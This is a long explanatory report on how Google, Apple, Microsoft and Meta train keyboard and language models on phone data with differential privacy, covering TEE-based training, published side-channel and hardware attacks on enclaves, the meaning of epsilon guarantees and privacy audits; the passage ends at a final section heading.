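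The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users, because each phone had to add its own noise before uploading.

The earlier method gave a strong guarantee if the server didn't look at individual uploads. If it did, epsilon was 10 per device per day, which lets one device's data make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely. The new method has an epsilon of ln(3), about 1.1, per device per week, which limits that factor to three. This stronger guarantee depends on the TEE keeping individual uploads hidden.

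*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) describes a second use, in the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones. Some users had agreed to share transcripts to help improve the app. A four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model sorted the transcripts by topic inside a TEE, and Google received only noisy totals for each topic. Developers could change the question they asked the model without weakening the guarantee, because the program added the noise to the totals afterward.

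Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as user-level, with an epsilon of 1. But Cheu and colleagues write in their technical paper that the system treated each upload as a separate unit. Someone who uploaded several transcripts separately would have weaker protection, unless the app limited how often each person could upload.

### Results for Gboard's language models

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the older one on a Japanese model and an English model. Both systems used contributions from 6,500 phones in each round.

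| Model and measure | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: phones whose data the model used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English: most rounds one phone's data could join | 8 | 3 |
| English: fewest rounds between those turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| English: noise multiplier needed for a rho of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English, live test: rho | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English, live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

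About 20.5 million available phones never received a training task for the Japanese model under the older system. Another 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one, for example because the owner unplugged the phone. In the new system, a phone only has to prepare and upload its text, so interruptions are rare. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

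This also spread the training over more people. Both Japanese models trained for 3,000 rounds, or about 19.5 million turns, which averages 2.3 turns per contributing phone in the older system and 1.1 in the new one.

The English model's figures for turns and noise cover 5,000 rounds of training, which used 11.8 million uploads in the new system. Better spacing of each phone's turns cut the noise needed by 46%. Google could use this reduction to make the model more accurate, strengthen the privacy guarantee or do some of each.

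Google tested versions of the new English model live on groups of 3.5 million phones. The best version had about a third of the existing model's rho, after both were adjusted to the same noise method. At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, the simple conversion gives an epsilon of 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same.

Daly and colleagues also say that the new system makes models more accurate, but in the live test, privacy improved with no clear change for users. They tried only one combination of training settings for each model, so better settings might improve either privacy or accuracy.

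### Sending the text to the server

The new system gives up the original aim of federated learning, which was to keep people's text on their phones. In 2024, Google's researchers had already proposed a new definition of federated learning, based on whether people control their data and which programs may use it. This definition allows a server to process the data.

Uploading text instead of updates is a smaller change than it might seem, because Suliman and Leith had shown that a server could recover many of the words from the updates. But the updates represented every word outside the small dictionary as "unknown", whereas the uploaded text could include passwords or unusual names unless the phone removed them first.

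The new system also stores data for longer. The older server could discard each update soon after adding it to the total, while the new one keeps encrypted text from millions of people until training ends. The key service deletes its keys after a set period (30 days in one example), which makes the text unreadable. But the service relies on a clock that the operator controls, so outsiders can't verify the deletion, as Cheu and colleagues acknowledge.

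Whether this trade is worthwhile depends mainly on how well the hardware works. The new system gives much better protection against a curious employee, a programming mistake or a company that secretly changes how it uses the data, as long as the hardware is working properly. If the hardware fails, an attacker could read people's exact sentences, which the older system never collected.

### What the operator can see from outside

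An operator who can't read a TEE's memory may still learn something through side channels. For example, the operator can use the hypervisor to see when a program accesses a particular 4-kilobyte block of memory, and the pattern of accesses may depend on the private data.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, found such a leak in the code that Gboard uses to discover new words. The team, which included Google researchers, tested the code with website addresses instead of words. They ran it once with ten copies of "normal.com" and once with nine copies plus "embarrassing.com". The second run took longer because the program had to create and process an extra entry, and the delay was visible from outside the TEE.

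In a simplified version of the program, an attacker could submit 99 copies of one address from fake phones and then watch the program process a real person's upload. The researchers trained the attack on 1,500 runs in which the person sent the same address and 1,500 in which the person sent a particular different one. The attack could then distinguish the two cases perfectly. Choosing between two known addresses is easier than reading an unknown message, but the researchers also tried to identify which of 301 revealing websites someone had visited, and did far better than guessing.

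The differential privacy guarantee covered only the program's published results, so it didn't prevent these leaks. Zhang and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at a strict setting. This hid the number of real entries in the program's last stage, but an earlier stage still leaked information through more detailed memory patterns.

The researchers didn't test Gboard's model training, which could leak in a similar way. A language model looks up a row of numbers for each word in its input. In the Gboard model that Suliman and Leith extracted, each row has 96 numbers, so a 4-kilobyte block could hold about ten rows. If training used a similar table without hiding the lookups, an observer might be able to narrow each word down to about ten possibilities.

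The chip makers largely leave this problem to software developers. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a security notice, classifies all the techniques in the study as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. The newest AMD chips in the study block two of the side channels, but not those based on memory blocks and the processor's cache. Intel's TDX also has side channels, which Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) examine in *TDXRay*.

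### Attacks on the hardware itself

Other attacks get around the hardware's protection directly. In 2025, researchers disclosed two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its socket. Both work because the same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires changes to the processor, so a robust fix isn't close.

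In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that discards some changes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. An attacker could install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. On Intel's TDX, the attack can forge the attestation that is supposed to prove which software is running.

These attacks require physical access to the server. Cloud companies guard their data centers closely, which helps against outside attackers, but here Google both guards the servers and is the company the system is supposed to restrain. Eichner and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from the system's guarantee, so users still have to trust Google not to tamper with its own machines. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the operator and the chip maker don't collude.

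Some attacks need only software, though the attacker must already control much of the server. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. Mior interferes with the processor as it sets up memory protections. In laboratory tests, it let the attacker read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. Mior could also make a malicious program appear as a harmless one in an attestation report.

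The other attack, Skyfall, recovers data that the processor leaves behind when a virtual machine fails to start. Its developers, who included Google researchers, used it to obtain a disk-encryption key. AMD planned to send server makers the remaining fixes for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December.

Forged attestation could be particularly damaging to Google's system. If an operator could make a fake key service look genuine, phones would encrypt their text with a key that let the operator read everything they sent.

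Google can set access policies that require a minimum firmware version, which excludes servers without the latest fixes, and auditors can see whether it has done so. But this protection fails if an attacker can fake the version number. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) faked it on the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP by extracting the secret from which each chip derives its signing keys. A system that accepted those chips could no longer rely on their attestation reports.

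These studies show that a valid attestation report is strong evidence, but not proof, of which program ran. None of them shows that anyone has attacked Google's training system.

### Relying less on the hardware

Google's researchers expect more side channels to be found. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that combines trusted execution environments (TEEs) with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can decrypt only the combined total. Even someone who broke into the TEE shouldn't be able to read an individual message.

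Google is applying this to statistics about Android's safety features, not to Gboard's training. A server can calculate a total without reading each person's data, but Gboard's new training program works directly on people's text. Gascón and Raykova say they are exploring ways to support more kinds of calculation.

Takagi and Hasegawa propose a different approach, in which phones keep their text, send updates and help monitor the server. In each round, a random group of phones checks proofs from the TEE that the server has used the right noise and hasn't returned to an earlier state. An operator who controls some phones can't ensure that only those phones do the checking. The chance that a false proof passes can be as low as about one in 100 million.

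This method needs only one server with a TEE and a small amount of trusted code, which makes errors easier to find. But it still relies on the TEE to protect the updates, and phones would have to do the training themselves again.

Google's system still needs a way to hide from the operator which uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs. Either method could strengthen the privacy guarantee without adding noise.

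So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, which is large enough for the Gboard models described earlier. The experiments needed as few as 14 machines. Training much larger models efficiently may require graphics chips that can protect private data and faster communication between the TEEs.

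## What do other companies do, and how are larger phone models trained?

Apple, Microsoft and Meta have also trained models on data from users' phones or keyboards, but they have published much less than Google about how well they protect it. Microsoft set a target epsilon of 14 for a SwiftKey keyboard model. Apple adds noise when it learns from typing and email, but gives no epsilon in its descriptions of either method. Meta trained a next-word model without differential privacy. Google and Apple train larger models on artificial text and use noisy signals from private data to choose the most realistic examples.

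| System | What it learns from | Where the company adds noise | Protected unit | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gboard models | Typing | On the server | One device | Epsilon from 0.994 to 13.69, delta 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Microsoft: SwiftKey model | Typing that users agree to share | On the server | Unclear: one user or one data point | Target epsilon of 14, delta 10⁻⁸ |
| Apple: keyboard models (2021) | Typing | On the phone and the server | Not stated | No figures |
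| Apple: email features (2025) | Which artificial messages resemble users' email | On the phone | Not stated | No figures |
| Meta: next-word model (2021) | Text on phones | Nowhere | None | None |
| Meta: classifiers (2022) | Activity in apps | On the phone or the server | Not stated | No figures |

### Microsoft's SwiftKey

SwiftKey users can choose to share fragments of what they type with Microsoft. Microsoft says it anonymizes these fragments and removes personal or unusual words. It then trains the model on its own servers instead of using federated learning.

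Abouelenin and colleagues explain that Microsoft trained older SwiftKey models only on text typed in 2018 or earlier because of privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR, and that these models handled recent language poorly. Differential privacy later allowed Microsoft to train on newer text.

Abouelenin and colleagues describe a model that takes up about 6 megabytes. They trained it on web pages and Twitter posts, then on up to 628 million sentences from 6.8 million SwiftKey users. The target epsilon of 14 comes from their initial experiments. They trained the model for longer before testing it with users, and they give no separate epsilon for that version.

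It's also unclear whether the guarantee protects all of a user's data or just one data point. Abouelenin and colleagues say they apply differential privacy at user level, but their definition compares datasets that differ in a single data point. Some users contributed about 67,000 sentences and others 20. Each training step used about 64,000 sentences, with at most one per user, and every sentence had the same chance of selection.

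In the larger dataset, each sentence had about a one in 10,000 chance of being selected for a given training step. Someone with 20 sentences would therefore contribute to about one step in 500, while someone with 67,000 would contribute to almost all of the 28,000 steps. The formula that Abouelenin and colleagues quote for privacy loss depends on the share of the training data used in each step. If they calculated epsilon from the chance of selecting one sentence, the guarantee for the person with 67,000 sentences would be far weaker than an epsilon of 14 suggests.

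With more data, differential privacy reduced accuracy much less. It lowered next-word accuracy on short samples of typing from 17.05% to 16.31% with 1.9 million users, but only from 17.27% to 17.17% with 6.8 million. These results are for the keyboard, not the suggestions in Microsoft's email programs.

### Apple's keyboard

Apple first built its system for federated tuning, which adjusts a few settings instead of training a whole model. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's server sends phones several possible settings for a feature. Each phone tries them on its own stored data and reports how well they worked. The server then uses the reports to choose the next settings. In one test, Apple tuned six settings used to rank news articles, and users then viewed 1.98% more articles a day.

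A report on a few settings reveals much less than an update to millions of parameters. Apple removes user and device identities from these reports, but Paulik and colleagues don't mention adding noise.

Apple later added federated learning and used it to train language models for keyboard predictions and corrections. Each phone adds noise to its update and encrypts it. A service on Apple's server decrypts the updates, combines them in memory and adds more noise to the resulting model. Only people who have agreed to share data take part.

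Paulik and colleagues call the phone's noise a "relaxed" form of local differential privacy, in which each phone's noise has to protect its owner without help from other phones. They don't give an epsilon for either layer of noise. Apple's system also lacked secure aggregation, so the service that combined the updates could see each phone's noisy update separately.

### Apple's method for email

Apple wants to improve features such as email summaries without collecting anyone's email. In a method it announced in 2025, phones report which artificial messages most resemble their owners' real ones. Apple describes these steps:

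1. Apple creates many artificial messages without looking at users' email. One example asks whether the recipient would like to play tennis tomorrow.
2. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners share analytics with Apple.
4. Each phone turns a few recent emails into embeddings and finds the closest artificial message.
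5. The phone reports its choice, with noise to protect the true answer.
6. Apple finds the most popular messages. It can use them to create training or test data, or write variations (such as replacing tennis with soccer) and repeat the process.

Apple says the protections are very similar to those for Genmoji, its feature for making custom emoji, where phones sometimes send a random answer. In an invented example, suppose 10,000 phones each choose one of 100 messages. Each phone reports its true choice 10% of the time and otherwise reports one of the 100 at random. A message that no phone chose would still get about 90 reports. If 500 phones chose the tennis message, it would get about 140.

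Apple could see that tennis was popular, but most of the 140 reports would be random. A phone would report "tennis" with a probability of 10.9% if that was its true choice and 0.9% if it wasn't. The first probability is about 12 times the second, so epsilon for one report would be about 2.5.

Apple's description omits the real epsilon and how often one phone may answer. The frequency matters because the privacy losses from repeated answers add up. *Learning with privacy at scale* describes how Apple had earlier deployed the same general approach, local differential privacy, to hundreds of millions of users.

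Apple also says it doesn't train its foundation models (the general-purpose models behind these features) on users' private data or interactions. The email method is consistent with that statement if Apple is referring only to users' actual messages, but users' email still influences which artificial messages Apple uses.

When Apple described the method, the company was using it in test versions of its software and planned to extend it to email summaries. On its current Apple Intelligence privacy page, dated September 2026, Apple says that if people share analytics, it may collect aggregated trends about the content these features process. The page gives no privacy figures.

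### Meta's Papaya

Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, describe how Meta trained a next-word model using a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Phones in this system can send updates whenever they finish, without waiting for a group. They therefore can't easily agree on masks with each other, as phones do in ordinary secure aggregation. Meta uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) on its server to remove the masks:

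1. The phone checks the TEE's software and sends it a 16-byte secret, from which both can generate the same mask.
2. The phone adds the mask to its update and sends the result to Meta's ordinary server.
3. The server adds up the masked updates from many phones.
4. The TEE adds up the masks and gives the server the total to subtract.

The ordinary server receives only masked updates, and the TEE receives only the short secrets. This is also faster than sending every update to the TEE, which Huba and colleagues estimate would take about 6.5 seconds for 1,000 updates of 20 megabytes each.

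The masks hide individual updates but don't stop the model from memorizing text. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for future work, and adding it could slow training or make the model less accurate. Meta's system trained fastest when it changed the model after every 100 updates. With the same clipping limit and noise multiplier, the noise in an average of 100 updates is 65 times as large as in an average of 6,500, the number Gboard typically uses.

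The following year, Meta (2022) said it was evaluating federated learning with differential privacy. *Applied Federated Learning* (Stojkovic, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2022) describes using it for models that make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will click on something. Engineers can add noise on each phone or in the TEE after combining the updates. Adding it in the TEE gives more accurate models and faster training. Neither publication gives an epsilon.

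*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer Meta system for collecting statistics, which isn't meant for training language models. Meta's analysts choose epsilon separately for each question, so the system has no single epsilon. A phone can reject a question if the settings don't meet the phone's own limits.

### Why larger models need another method

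Google's system for training on phones with differential privacy works reliably only for models of about 10 million parameters, according to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*. Gemini Nano, the language model Google uses for proofreading in Gboard, has billions of parameters.

At four bytes per parameter, an update to Gboard's 6.4-million-parameter model is about 26 megabytes. An update to every parameter of a three-billion-parameter model would be 12 gigabytes. Training only a small add-on makes the update much smaller, but the phone still has to run the full model and needs more memory than in ordinary use. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that phones' limited memory and computing power had become the main obstacle to training larger models.

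Training in TEEs on a server avoids the phone's limits, but Google hasn't yet used that system for models this large. For proofreading, it trained Gemini Nano on artificial text instead.

### Google's artificial typing

Google first trained Gboard's small models on artificial text, then on real typing. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* describes how a large language model selected web pages about subjects that people might discuss on their phones, rewrote some of them as conversations and invented other conversations. The invented conversations varied in details such as the sender's age, the time of day, the recipient and the topic.

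They then trained small models on different collections of text and tested them on real typing from US phones, before any training on users' text:

| Training text | Size | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 782 GB | 11.82% |
| Web pages chosen by the language model | 136 GB | 14.25% |
| Artificial conversations | 29 GB | 13.08% |
| Chosen pages and artificial conversations | 166 GB | 14.52% |

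Most of the improvement came from choosing better web pages, and the conversations added only a little. In India, the combined text raised accuracy from 4.41% to 5.25%, but the conversations alone did worse than ordinary web pages.

The better starting point also shortened private training. The US model reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds on real typing, while the model that started from ordinary web pages needed 1,100. Stopping earlier could strengthen the privacy guarantee. In live tests where both models had the same guarantee and number of rounds, US users with the better-started model changed 0.64% fewer words and typed 0.11% faster. In India, the gains were only 0.05% and 0.04%.

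The researchers then used the privately trained model to find artificial text that resembled real typing. They scored each example with two versions of the small model, one from before private training and one from after. Suppose the average log-probability per word of "running late, save me a seat" rose from −4.2 to −3.1 (invented figures). The increase would suggest that people type similar messages, so the researchers would keep the example. They also removed examples that scored too low or contained too many words outside the model's dictionary.

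This reduced the 166 gigabytes of text to 32. A new model trained on the smaller collection reached 15.09% accuracy on US typing, compared with 14.52% for one trained on the full collection. The researchers treated this as a preliminary study and didn't train the new model on users' text.

### How the privacy guarantee carries over

Artificial text can still reveal private information. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a language model can copy details from its training text into what it writes. For example, if a company trained a model on users' email without differential privacy, the model's artificial emails could contain real phone numbers.

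If the company trains that model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers any amount of text the model writes and any other model trained on that text. In Google's method, a large model writes the text and a small model filters it, and only the small model has access to users' typing. The small model's guarantee therefore covers the choice of examples and the larger model trained on them.

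Google can filter any number of datasets with the same small model without adding to the privacy loss. The privacy guarantee also holds if someone copies the larger model from a phone, provided Google hasn't used private data in any other way.

The guarantee covers users' typing but not the public web pages that trained the large model. An artificial message could still repeat a real person's details from one of those pages, so Google also scans the artificial text for personal information.

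### Proofreading with Gemini Nano

In 2025, Google used this approach to improve proofreading. A larger Gemini model added grammatical errors to clean sentences, and a program added typing mistakes. This produced about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct sentences.

Two small models of about 8 million parameters then scored the correct sentences. One had trained only on public text. The other had also trained on users' typing, with an epsilon below 10. The researchers combined the scores into a weight for each sentence:

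weight = 0.01 + 1.99 × σ(40.64 × private score − 30.44 × public score − 1.59)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the weight is between 0.01 and 2. The scores are average log-probabilities per word. If the public score is −4.0, a private score of −2.9 gives a weight of 1.82, but −3.0 gives 0.30.

The researchers fitted the numbers in the formula so that weighted test results would better predict how ten earlier proofreading models had performed with real users. They then kept sentences with a weight of at least 1, about half the total, for the final stage of training.

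In live tests, the new model did 2.47% to 7.18% better than one trained on Google's older data, on measures such as how often users accepted its corrections. The new model was also trained on far more text, so these results don't show how much the private signals helped.

A separate comparison suggests that their contribution was modest. Selecting sentences by weight raised the share of acceptable corrections from 69.2% to 70.5% on one test set and lowered it from 86.0% to 85.8% on another. Xu and Zhang report that Google has since used these methods in a proofreading tool it offers to other app developers.

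### Models that learn from one person

A phone can also adapt a shared model to its owner by training it further on the owner's text. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, found that this helped a significant fraction of users and developed a way to check whether it made predictions worse for others.

Improving the shared model can help less once a keyboard has learned from its user. When Microsoft tested its new SwiftKey model, the error rate fell from 7.34% to 7.21% for the newest users. For everyone else, it changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. Abouelenin and colleagues think this is because SwiftKey's personal model soon learns enough to outweigh improvements in the shared one.

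Differential privacy isn't suitable for a personal model, because the model is supposed to learn unusual words that only its owner types. The main protection is to keep the model on the phone, behind the phone's encryption and screen lock. Anyone who copied it would have a model trained on one person's text, like the models from which Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card numbers. They could also compare it with the shared model to see what the personal model had learned.

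A personal model's results can leave the phone even if the model doesn't. In the speech recognition system that Paulik and colleagues describe, the phone learned names and phrases from sources such as the owner's contacts and search history. It then sent its transcript to Apple's server, which combined it with one the server had made. The phone's transcript could therefore include a contact's name that the server might not have recognized by itself.

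Backups can also take personal data off the phone. Microsoft says SwiftKey keeps a person's language data on their Android phone unless they choose to use a SwiftKey account. For people who turn on backup, SwiftKey now saves their learned words in their own OneDrive folder, a change Microsoft planned to complete by the end of May 2026. The words are readable so that users can inspect and delete them, but anyone who breaks into the OneDrive account can read them too.

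## How much protection do the published guarantees give?

The published guarantees limit what an attacker can learn about one person, but epsilon alone makes the usual risk look worse than it is. Under the guarantee for Google's 2022 Spanish keyboard model, an attacker who was 1% sure that someone's phone had helped train the model could in theory become 99% sure, but only if the random noise added in training had a one-in-ten-billion outcome. An attacker who wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the phones that didn't take part could identify at most 3.5% of those that did. Tests suggest that someone with only the finished model can learn much less. But each published figure covers one device and one training run, and Google hasn't published a total for people who have used its keyboard for years.

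### What an attacker could come to believe

An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a phone took part puts the odds at 1 to 99. Under differential privacy, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^epsilon, apart from the rare exceptions that delta allows.

By the simple conversion, the Spanish model's rho of 0.81 gives an epsilon of 9.45. Since e^9.45 is about 12,700, odds of 1 to 99 could rise to 12,700 to 99, taking a belief from 1% to 99%. The English model that Google tested in 2026 had a rho of 0.215 and an epsilon of 4.66, so the same starting odds could rise to about 106 to 99, or 52%.

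How certain an attacker can become also depends on how strong their suspicion was beforehand. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues point out in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) that an epsilon of 5 can raise an attacker's suspicion from 10% to 94%. Google's strongest guarantee for a next-word model, an epsilon of 0.994, would keep a suspicion that started at 1% below 3%.

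### How often an attacker would succeed

The same guarantee also limits how many participants an attacker can detect. With the bell-curve noise that Gboard's training uses, the attacker's best evidence about a phone behaves like a single score. For phones that didn't take part, the scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For phones that did, the average is at most

mu = √(2 × rho)

A rho of 0.81 gives a mu of 1.27, and a rho of 0.215 gives a mu of 0.66. To accuse only 0.1% of the phones that didn't take part, the attacker has to ignore every score below 3.09. A participant's score passes that cutoff only 3.5% of the time when mu is 1.27, and 0.75% of the time when mu is 0.66.

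Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 phones took part. Under the Spanish model's guarantee, the attacker would flag at most about 35 of them, along with 99 phones that didn't take part. So at most about a quarter of the flagged phones would have taken part, compared with about 7% under the English model's guarantee.

Millions of phones take part, so whether a particular one did is rarely a secret in itself. The text on the phone matters more, and the same mathematics limits how well an attacker can guess it. The last row of the table covers an attacker guessing a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, such as one word in a sentence. A blind guess would be right 0.01% of the time.

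| Most an attacker could achieve | Portuguese (Portugal), rho 1.86 | Spanish, rho 0.81 | English, rho 0.215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a phone took part, starting from 1% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 52% |
| Participants detected with 0.1% false alarms | 12% | 3.5% | 0.75% |
| Accuracy when half the phones took part | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| Correct guesses of the secret | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

### Why the two readings differ

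The belief calculation assumes that training produces the most revealing model it could, while the detection rate measures how often an attacker would succeed. For someone whose phone helped train the Spanish model, the chance that the noise yields evidence strong enough to raise an attacker's belief to 99% is at most one in ten billion. With 10 million participants, the chance of this happening to any of them is at most one in a thousand. For a typical participant, the attacker's belief would rise from 1% to about 2%.

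The detection rate is therefore better for estimating how many people a model puts at risk, or for comparing two models. The belief calculation suits people who need to know the worst that could happen because exposure would be disastrous for them, such as someone hiding from a violent partner.

Calculating the 3.5% limit on the detection rate requires knowing rho and the type of noise, not just a single pair of epsilon and delta. An epsilon of 9.45 alone allows the detection rate to be 12,700 times the false alarm rate, so it sets no limit when the false alarm rate is 0.1%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) recommends definitions that describe the whole trade-off between detection and false alarms, partly because people often misinterpret delta. Microsoft's target epsilon of 14 for SwiftKey is therefore less informative about typical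 risk than Google's figures are.

All these limits assume an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees every noisy update during training. A phone owner normally has only the finished model. No one has proved how much this reduces the risk for a model like Gboard's, so researchers try to measure it.

### Attacking a model to measure its privacy

A privacy audit is a controlled attack. Researchers add test data to some training runs or rounds and leave it out of others, then count how often an attack can tell the difference. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the formula that converts the results into a minimum value for epsilon:

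epsilon ≥ ln((detection rate − delta) / false alarm rate)

If an attack detects 40% of the test data with 5% false alarms (invented figures), epsilon must be at least ln(8), or about 2.1. A company that had promised an epsilon of 1 would have broken its promise. Auditors use cautious estimates of both rates, because chance can skew the results of a small test.

At Meta, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, tested what a malicious participant could learn from the combined update. Their canary was a training example, either a picture or a piece of text, and the audit worked like this:

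1. Adjust the canary until its effect on the model is as different as possible from other people's updates.
2. Freeze the model and run 100 practice rounds, with a 50% chance of including the canary in each.
3. Measure how strongly each noisy total points in the canary's direction, and use this to guess whether the canary was present.
4. Convert the errors into an epsilon for one round, then estimate the total for the whole training run.

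The measured epsilon for a single round was a fifth to a quarter of the proven limit. For a model that classified photos of celebrities, the estimated total epsilon was about 6, against a proven limit of 50. That estimate assumes that the server picks participants at random, which isn't possible for a phone keyboard. With only 100 practice rounds, the method also couldn't normally measure an epsilon above 3.89 for one round, however much the model leaked.

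### What the finished model reveals

Andrew and colleagues, most of them at Google, developed an audit that takes place during a single ordinary training run. They add fake clients that send updates in random directions, at the largest size that clipping allows. In a model with millions of parameters, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so if the finished model aligns even slightly with a fake client's direction, that client probably took part.

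The audit used a next-word model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on Stack Overflow posts from 341,000 users. Each user took part in training once. Adding 1,000 fake clients lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The table compares the proven limits with the audit's estimates.

| Proven epsilon | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the finished model |
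|---|---|---|
| No limit (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The last column best matches the situation of a phone owner with one copy of the model. Judging by these results, even a little noise seems to give considerable protection against that person. In a similar test on handwritten characters, the estimate for the finished model was 0.74 when the proven epsilon was 12, which is within the range of Gboard's guarantees.

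These low figures may not apply directly to a keyboard. The estimates rose sharply when the fake clients took part two, four or eight times, and some of Gboard's guarantees allow a client to take part up to eight times. The audit also didn't cover an attacker who saves several released versions. Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimate isn't a formal limit, and one result in the table, 382, is higher than the proven limit of 300.

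Audits of the same model can also produce different estimates. Andrew and colleagues compared their method with CANIFE on pictures of clothing, where the proven epsilon was 34.5. Their method estimated epsilon at 6.8, and CANIFE estimated it at 0.88. CANIFE's estimate was too low, because a direct attack showed that the true value was at least about 1.8.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to get more information out of one training run. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes the results of an influential early method as loose. The values measured with that method were far below the proven limits, and nobody could tell whether the attack was weak or the model was safe.

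*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap between measured and proven epsilon by using each canary's score directly. Older methods turn the score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information about the strength of the evidence. On an image model with a proven epsilon of 8, the new method measured at least 6.65, while two earlier methods measured 4.70 and 3.33.

The auditors in this test could see every noisy update. Their result suggests that the proven limits are close to the actual privacy loss for an attacker with that much access. Much of the gap that Andrew and colleagues found for finished models probably arises because the attacker sees so little of the training.

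Agrawal and colleagues also planted three programming errors in the training, each of which broke the promised epsilon of 8:

| Error | True epsilon | Measured minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 21.98 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 16.16 |

Their audit detected all three, while one earlier method detected two and the other none. The same approach works for DP-FTRL and matrix factorization, the methods used to train Gboard's models.

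Audits are less informative when the guarantee is strong. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports measured values close to zero, with large differences between runs, for image models with a proven epsilon of 1. At that level, an audit could easily miss an error that doubled epsilon.

An audit can therefore disprove a guarantee but can't prove one, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Andrew and colleagues compare this to SHA-3, a widely used cryptographic function. Nobody has proved it secure, but people trust it because experts have tried for years to break it. Privacy audits haven't yet had that much scrutiny, and the ones described here tested research models, not a keyboard model taken from a phone. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend audits as a supplement to formal guarantees.

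### People with several devices, and devices that break the rules

Google's guarantee applies to each device separately. Someone whose phone and tablet both helped train the 2026 English model would have a rho of 0.86, slightly higher than the rho for a single device under the 2022 Spanish model. Xu and colleagues reply that anyone can calculate the weaker guarantee for several devices from the published one. They also note that when several people share a device, the device-level guarantee protects them more strongly than a user-level guarantee would, because it covers all of their text together.

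The guarantee also covers only "well-behaved" clients, meaning those that follow the training rules, including limits on how often they take part. Xu and colleagues say that a device that breaks the rules weakens only its own guarantee. Malicious updates might help an attacker get closer to the limit on another person's privacy loss, but they can't raise that limit. A fault in Google's participation timer would be more serious, because it could affect many phones that no one had tampered with.

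### Trial runs and public text

The guarantees that Xu and colleagues give do not account for tuning, which they describe as modest. They report that the best settings were similar across Gboard's models, so most of the tuning seemed unnecessary.

Even a few trial runs can weaken privacy protection, though. In the team's comparison runs with 500 phones per round, the noise multiplier was so low (0.54) that participating once gave a phone a rho of at least 1.7, about twice the total for the 2022 Spanish model. Relatively few phones took part in those runs, but those phones would have received unfinished versions of the models.

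Choosing which version of a model to release is less of a concern because the guarantee already covers every version from the training run. The choice can reveal only any extra information from the test results. Daly and colleagues suggest that in future the published training program could compare settings itself, which would let outsiders see how much tuning was done.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the public web pages that Gboard's models are trained on first, so it doesn't protect someone whose address appears on one of them. Although these pages are already public, a model could keep the address after the page is taken down. Gboard's limited vocabulary makes this less likely for unusual names and numbers.

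### Secrets that a group shares

Protection is weaker for groups, which lets a keyboard learn new slang but can also expose a family's private business. If four relatives write about the same arrest, rho for the group is 16 times the figure for one phone. For the English model, the group's rho is 3.44, and an attacker with a 0.1% false alarm rate could detect the family's contribution up to 32% of the time, compared with 0.75% for one phone.

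Stronger noise would help protect small groups like this one. If a whole company or village shares a secret, the operator has to remove the text containing it before training or accept the risk.

### The total over years of use

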